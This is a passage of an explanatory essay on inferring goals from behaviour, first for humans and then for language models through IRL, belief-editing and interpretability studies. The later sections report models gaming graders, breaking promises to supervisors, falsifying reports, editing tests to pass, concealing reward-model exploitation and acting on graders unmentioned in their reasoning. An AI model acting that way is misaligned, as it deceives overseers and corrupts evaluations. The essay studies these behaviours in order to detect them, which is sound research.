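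All the demonstrators were simulated, and each had the same bias in every grid. Real people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks, so what a machine learns about someone's planning in chess may not apply to their finances. We also rarely know exactly what people want, except in cases such as games, where most players want to win.

### More hidden parts, more explanations

Modelling people's beliefs, attention or planning gives an observer another way to explain the same behaviour, so a richer model can make the reward harder to identify. The commuter's policy, for example, consists of two numbers, the probability of going from Home and the probability of staying at Work. A richer model could have nine unknowns: four rewards, four beliefs about the chance of ending up at Work after each action, and a discount factor. Rawat and Rust make a similar count for the general case and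 conclude that behaviour can't determine all these quantities without further restrictions.

Economists have long faced this problem with beliefs. Suppose a student is willing to pay up to 40 for a course that might lead to a job. They may think the chance of getting the job is 80% and value the job at 50, or think the chance is 40% and value the job at 100. Either way, the course is worth 40 to them. If we then tell the student that the chance is 80%, they will still pay up to 40 in the first case, but up to 80 in the second.

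The usual solution is to assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. The analyst can then estimate the beliefs from data on what really happens. This assumption is strong because it excludes the false rumours and misunderstandings that we may want to find. *Dynamic Decisions under Subjective Expectations*, by An, Hu and Xiao (2018), drops the assumption and presents a way to identify both beliefs and preferences from choices. Any such method must restrict the model in other ways because of the number of unknowns.

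Another approach is to ask people what they expect. Manski (2004) argues that economists should measure people's subjective probabilities instead of assuming them, and describes how surveys began to do so in the early 1990s. If the student says that the chance of getting the job is 40%, we can infer that they value it at 100. In *Correlated Beliefs*, Choukhmane and Earnest (2026) collected such data on a large scale by asking a representative sample of Americans twice, six months apart, about their expectations in ten areas, including house prices, inflation, their own income and how long they would live.

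Hypothetical choices can also separate beliefs from preferences. We could ask the student how much they would pay for the course if the job were guaranteed. If the answer is 100, and they would pay only 40 without the guarantee, they must think their chance of getting the job is 40%. *Revealed Beliefs and the Marriage Market Return to Education* uses this general idea, varying how much information people receive about future outcomes. It measured what parents in Rajasthan, India, believed about how a daughter's education and age at marriage relate to the quality of her match.

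Bets can mislead an observer about what someone believes. Tsakas (2022) notes that ordinary choices can't reveal beliefs unless we assume that a prize is worth the same to someone whatever happens. Suppose a commuter thinks the chance of rain is one in three, but money is worth twice as much to them when it rains because they need a taxi. They will be indifferent between winning £10 if it rains and winning £10 if it doesn't, so an observer may conclude that they think rain is as likely as not. Tsakas proposes another way of asking about beliefs to avoid this problem.

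These methods separate beliefs from preferences only because economists also assume how people combine the two, usually by maximising expected value. Someone who follows a rule of thumb may have no definite probability in mind, and will answer a survey question with a guess. The methods therefore solve part of the problem by assuming another part of the planner.

### When extra structure adds information

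Defenders of richer models can reply that they don't have to infer every hidden part from the same choices. For the driver who crosses a patch of ice, we could record where they were looking, or ask afterwards whether they noticed the ice. If they never saw it, we learn little from the crossing about how much they mind skidding. Including what the driver noticed in the model then reduces the ambiguity, because we have evidence for it besides the choice itself.

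Psychology can provide this kind of support by measuring a bias in one setting and using it to interpret behaviour in another. For example, researchers could measure how strongly someone prefers immediate rewards when choosing between sums of money, then use the result to interpret that person's gym attendance. This works only if the bias is similar in both settings, which researchers can check with people whose goals they know. A model that instead estimates both the bias and the reward from the gym visits can explain almost any pattern of visits.

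The speed of change can also help us tell wants from beliefs. New information can change a belief at once, whereas most basic wants change slowly. If the commuter stays at Home all week but leaves as soon as a friend says the trains are running, a false belief explains the week at Home much better than a dislike of Work does.

Speech and brain data still need interpretation. When a smoker says they want to quit, we have to judge whether they are sincere. When a scan shows activity in a brain region as someone reaches for a cigarette, we have to know what that activity means, which researchers work out partly from what people say and do. But the assumptions behind these interpretations are easier to test than a general assumption about human rationality. For instance, we can check whether smokers who say they want to quit are more likely to accept help that makes cigarettes harder to get.

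Some cases would remain difficult even with a complete account of the brain. We might know exactly how the digits of someone's social security number affect what they will pay for wine, and still have to decide whether a machine that shops for them should let the number influence what it pays. Most people would presumably want the machine to ignore the number. It's less obvious what the machine should do if the person enjoys the wine more because the bottle looks expensive.

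## Can behaviour show what a language model is pursuing?

Researchers now also use inverse reinforcement learning to study AI systems. In some ways a language model is easier to study than a human demonstrator, because researchers can ask it the same question thousands of times. If they trained the model themselves, they can also compare the inferred reward with the one they used.

But a model doesn't necessarily pursue the reward that shaped it. Suppose developers reward a model whenever a grader approves of its answers, and the grader approves of helpful ones. The model may have learned to help people or to please the grader. Both goals lead to the same answers as long as the grader judges well. It is therefore easier to find the training reward than to find out what the model is pursuing.

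### Prompts, answers and pairs

In the three studies that follow, the state is the prompt and the action is the whole answer. The answer ends the episode, so there is no next state, and the observer doesn't need to know any dynamics or discount factor.

The demonstrations are pairs of answers. Researchers give the same prompt to versions of a model from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, and assume that the demonstrator prefers the later version's answer. The inferred reward has to explain the difference between the two answers.

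Researchers can test an IRL method on a language model by comparing the reward the method infers with the one used in training. Developers fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, as described in the section on copying behaviour, and then train the language model to score well on it. If one answer scores 1 point higher than another, people should prefer it in 73% of comparisons. Researchers hide these scores from the IRL method until it has inferred a reward. Some use a simpler reference, such as a program that rates text for toxicity.

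### A narrower range of rewards

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) uses Bayesian IRL to infer a probability distribution over rewards. Each reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the language model's internal representation of a text, and the distribution is over the weights. The study covers seven models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, tested mainly on about 99,000 prompts for checking whether models write toxic text. A toxicity classifier supplied the true reward.

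They split the pairs of answers into five rounds and used the distribution from each round as the starting point for the next. They measured the remaining ambiguity with the log-determinant, which falls as the range of plausible weights narrows. For one model, Llama-3.2-1B, it was −196 with one round and −897 with five. But the inferred reward was no better at picking out the trained model's answer from each pair, which it did correctly 76% of the time with one round and 75% with five.

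The fall in the log-determinant looks large because it adds up the changes in all the weights. Llama-3.2-1B represents a text with 2,048 numbers, so the typical standard deviation of a weight fell by only about 16%. A narrower range is also not necessarily closer to the truth. When the commuter wanted a quiet room and the observer knew only about Home and Work, more data narrowed the observer's estimate around a wrong answer.

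Bou and colleagues provide better evidence by retraining the original model on the inferred reward. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing nonsense, and one entire continuation was "Edit. And". With the rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluent text, and toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward. This is a harder test than choosing between two existing answers, because a model in training will find and exploit answers that the reward wrongly favours.

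They also found that the inferred reward was more uncertain for texts unlike those used to infer it, with a correlation of 0.989 between the uncertainty and a measure of how unusual the text was. The uncertainty could be a useful warning, but the correlation follows almost automatically from the form of the reward. The reward is a weighted sum, so its uncertainty grows with the size of the numbers in it, and unusual texts have larger numbers.

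The study therefore recovered a reward that discourages toxic text on similar prompts. The study doesn't show whether the model was avoiding toxicity or whatever the classifier rated as toxic, because it used the classifier to define toxicity throughout.

### Better predictions from a worse reward

In *Learning from Failures*, an overlapping team (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) tried to learn more from the pairs that an inferred reward gets wrong or scores almost equally, which they call failures. Their method, Failure-Aware IRL, adds a second part to the reward that learns only from failures, and it requires the preferred answer to outscore the other by a wider margin in those pairs. It can find failures by checking the reward against true toxicity labels, or without labels by looking for pairs with a small or negative difference in score.

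They used four models with 135 million to 410 million parameters and collected 20,000 pairs for each. The table gives results for the largest, Pythia-410M. The first column of numbers is the chance that a random non-toxic text gets a higher score than a random toxic one. The second is a version of the STARC distance for lists of scores. A distance of 0 means the inferred and true rewards agree apart from their units, and the maximum is 2.

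| Method | Chance of ranking the non-toxic text higher | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 89.4% | 0.69 |
| Maximum entropy | 88.5% | 0.71 |
| Maximum margin, failures found with labels | 90.4% | 0.67 |
| Maximum entropy, failures found with labels | 90.9% | 0.63 |
| Maximum margin, failures found without labels | 89.8% | 0.85 |
| Maximum entropy, failures found without labels | 92.2% | 0.82 |

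The last method is the best at telling toxic from non-toxic text, but its reward is further from the true one than either standard method's. Patel and colleagues write that the version without labels came closest to the true reward, but their figures contradict this. Only the versions that used true labels got closer, and an auditor who doesn't know the true reward won't have those labels.

An inferred reward can easily classify answers well and still be a poor estimate of the true reward. Suppose the true rewards for three answers are 0, 1 and 10, and an observer infers 0, 9 and 10. The observer ranks all three correctly. But suppose a model must either write the middle answer every time or write the best and the worst equally often. Under the true rewards, it should choose the mixture, which earns 5 on average instead of 1. Under the inferred rewards, it would choose the middle answer,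 which earns 9 instead of 5.

Patel and colleagues also prove that the extra requirements shrink the set of rewards that fit. But these requirements can exclude the true reward. If the trained model's answer happens to be slightly more toxic than the original model's, a rule that it must score much higher is false.

Failure-Aware IRL was still useful in practice. A model trained on its rewards produced toxic outputs about 6% of the time, compared with 9% for standard IRL and 4% for the true reward.

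### Looking inside the inferred reward

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) wanted a reward that people could inspect for signs of reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the designers intended. They start from the relation behind direct preference optimization (DPO), in which an answer's reward depends on how much more likely training has made it, and train a separate network to estimate that reward. Given one answer from the trained model and four from the original, the network has to identify the one from the trained model. If the trained model is four times as likely as the original to write a certain answer, that answer's reward is log 4. If the other four answers each have a reward of 0, the network should choose it with probability 4 / (4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1), or 50%.

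They tested this on Llama-2-7B, trained separately with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the inferred and true rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89, and the two agreed on 84% to 88% of comparisons. They then trained new models on the inferred rewards to reproduce the original models. GPT-4 preferred the new model's answers to the original's 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no overall preference.

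These are the strongest results of the three studies, and the correlations are evidence that the method finds much of the training reward. Its success at reproducing behaviour is weaker evidence, because DPO did slightly better in a direct comparison and because any two models have a ratio of probabilities, whether or not either is pursuing anything. If training accidentally made a model use more semicolons, the inferred reward would favour semicolons. Beigi and colleagues accept that their method need not recover the exact training reward, as long as it explains how behaviour changed.

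To see what the inferred reward depends on, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another network's internal activity into features, only a few of which are active at once. The reward is approximately the sum of these features' contributions. They collected examples of known reward hacking and flagged features that contributed much more to the reward in those examples than usual. For a model that wrote needlessly long answers, they found 22 such features, which fell into groups such as restating the same point and adding unnecessary caveats.

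After Beigi and colleagues trained one model with a penalty on the flagged features, its refusal rate for harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, and it refused slightly more of the harmful ones than before. The method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, so it is less useful for kinds of hacking that nobody has noticed. The features also belong to the network that estimates the reward. They show what distinguishes the trained model's answers, but the language model may not represent those things in the same way.

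### Choices under changed conditions

All three studies test the inferred reward on prompts much like those used to infer it. We usually care more about what a model will do when conditions change, and even a correct reward may not be enough to predict that.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much an observer can predict about an agent whose model of the world is unknown. In the basic version, they assume that the agent makes the best choice according to its own model and that the observer can measure what it is trying to achieve. They also assume that the agent knows the effects of all its choices in the environment where the observer watches it, so it has no false beliefs about what has happened there. But the observer doesn't know what the agent expects in conditions that have never occurred.

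In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. Two of every five patients have good blood pressure. Treatment A cures one of these two and one of the other three. B cures both of these two and one of the other three, so the AI prefers B. Doctors then give every patient a second drug that makes their blood pressure good. Which treatment will the AI choose now?

The table shows two models of the world that both fit everything observed so far.

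| Patients cured out of five | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Without the second drug | 2 | 3 |
| With the second drug, according to the first model | 1 | 4 |
| With the second drug, according to the second model | 4 | 2 |

An AI with the first model chooses B, and an AI with the second chooses A. Their past behaviour is identical, so the observer can't tell which model a given AI has.

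The observer can still put limits on the AI's preference. The second drug changes nothing for the two patients who already had good blood pressure, so A will still cure one of them and B both. Nobody has seen how the other three respond once their blood pressure is good. At one extreme, A cures all three and B none, for totals of 4 and 2. At the other, B cures all three and A none, for totals of 5 and 1. The AI must therefore expect B's cure rate to be somewhere between 40 percentage points lower than A's and 80 points higher. In general,

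B's lead over A ≥ P(good pressure and B cures) − P(good pressure and A cures) − P(pressure not yet good)

If this lower limit is above 0, the observer can rule out A. Suppose eight in ten patients already had good blood pressure, and B cured all eight while A cured four. Even if A cured both of the other patients and B cured neither, B would have cured eight patients and A six, so the agent will choose B. The agent is predictable when the new conditions were already common in the old environment.

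Bellot and colleagues prove that limits of this kind are the best possible without further assumptions. Watching the agent in more environments can tighten them, much as a second environment helped identify the commuter's reward. But if the agent learns only that something will change, not how, the observer can't rule out any choice.

They also consider an AI that pursues something slightly different from what the observer measures. Suppose a patient who tests as healthy has at least a 90% chance of also being healthy by the AI's standard. The lower limit on B's lead then falls from −40 points to −64. If the observer knows nothing about how the two standards relate, the limit falls to −100, so past behaviour rules nothing out.

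These are limits on what an observer can guarantee, and a sensible guess may often be right. But an observer who wants a firmer answer needs to know something about what the agent believes. With a language model, researchers can change those beliefs and see how it behaves.

### Changing what a model believes

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to distinguish a model that does what its users or developers want from one that does what it believes its grader rewards. The paper calls the second tendency reward-seeking.

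The researchers train the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that treat a claim about what the grader rewards as an established fact. The documents describe what someone rewards or prefers but leave out how AI models respond, so that the model can't copy a described response. Stating the claim in a prompt wouldn't work well, because the model might not believe it, or might recognise a test and do what it thinks the testers want.

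Changing one of a model's beliefs isn't enough to show what it is pursuing. Suppose a model learns that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, and starts using them instead of ordinary loops. It may be trying to please graders, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too and be trying to please users. Højmark and colleagues saw this inference about users in early experiments.

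They therefore give the model two opposed beliefs. One copy learns that graders reward comprehensions and users prefer loops, while another learns the reverse. The measure is

gap = rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate of comprehensions in the second copy

A model that optimises only for the grader uses comprehensions in the first copy and loops in the second, so its gap is 100 percentage points. A model that optimises only for users does the opposite, so its gap is −100. A model that ignores both has a gap of 0, however often it uses comprehensions. All three might have written the same code before the change.

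To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gaps correctly showed whom each version had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, because the original model already favoured the grader and the gap moved towards users after training. This is plausible, but it implies that the sign of a gap can mislead when training is weak, and that a change in the gap is safer evidence.

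They then studied four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average over 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader against each of the other parties more often as training went on. Its preferences changed much less when the conflict didn't involve the grader.

In a test of honesty, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then either break the promise or fail the task. One copy of the model learned that graders reward finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

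| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Comparing the two copies of the late model shows that its honesty depended largely on what it believed about the grader. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result. If we had seen only the copy that kept its promise 91% of the time, we might have concluded that the model valued honesty.

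The method also worked on two models that the team hadn't trained. Both came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. The average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points for the model based on gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original, and 15 points for the model based on Kimi K2.5, compared with 2 for the original. Redwood had independently formed the impression that the gpt-oss-120b model had become more strongly reward-seeking.

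This is better evidence about objectives than a good fit to ordinary behaviour, because the objectives make opposite predictions. But the researchers compared only the parties they thought of, so something else could matter more to the model than any of them. The gap also does not show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. The false documents may also have changed more than the intended beliefs. The evidence of growth during training comes from one run, mostly on short coding tasks.

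### Written reasoning and internal features

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning sometimes reveals an objective directly. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asked for an odd number, but a stray block of text mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should give an even number. However, in tests designed to bring out such behaviour, two of the o3 models wrote about graders in 30% to 32% of cases and acted to satisfy them in 39% to 42%, so they sometimes acted to satisfy a grader without mentioning one.

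A model's internal activity can reveal what its written output leaves out. Højmark and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic on its model Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. In a later model, Claude Fable 5, Anthropic also suppressed the internal representation of the grader. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the representation was affecting behaviour.

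Researchers can test such methods on models with objectives they planted themselves. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a test with three planted objectives, including promoting a dessert called Lunaria Mousse. In all six runs, the search ranked a feature for the planted objective first. Suppressing such features removed the planted behaviour completely. But the search compared prompts that brought out the behaviour with prompts that didn't, so the researchers already knew which behaviour to look for.

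An objective is harder to identify when the model hides it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a model that exploits flaws in reward models and conceals that it does so. Researchers could use it to compare what IRL, changes to the model's beliefs, its written reasoning and its internal features each reveal about the same known objective.

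Neither a model's written reasoning nor its internal representations are enough on their own to show what it is pursuing. A model can leave its real reasons out of its written reasoning, and it can represent a grader internally without trying to satisfy it.
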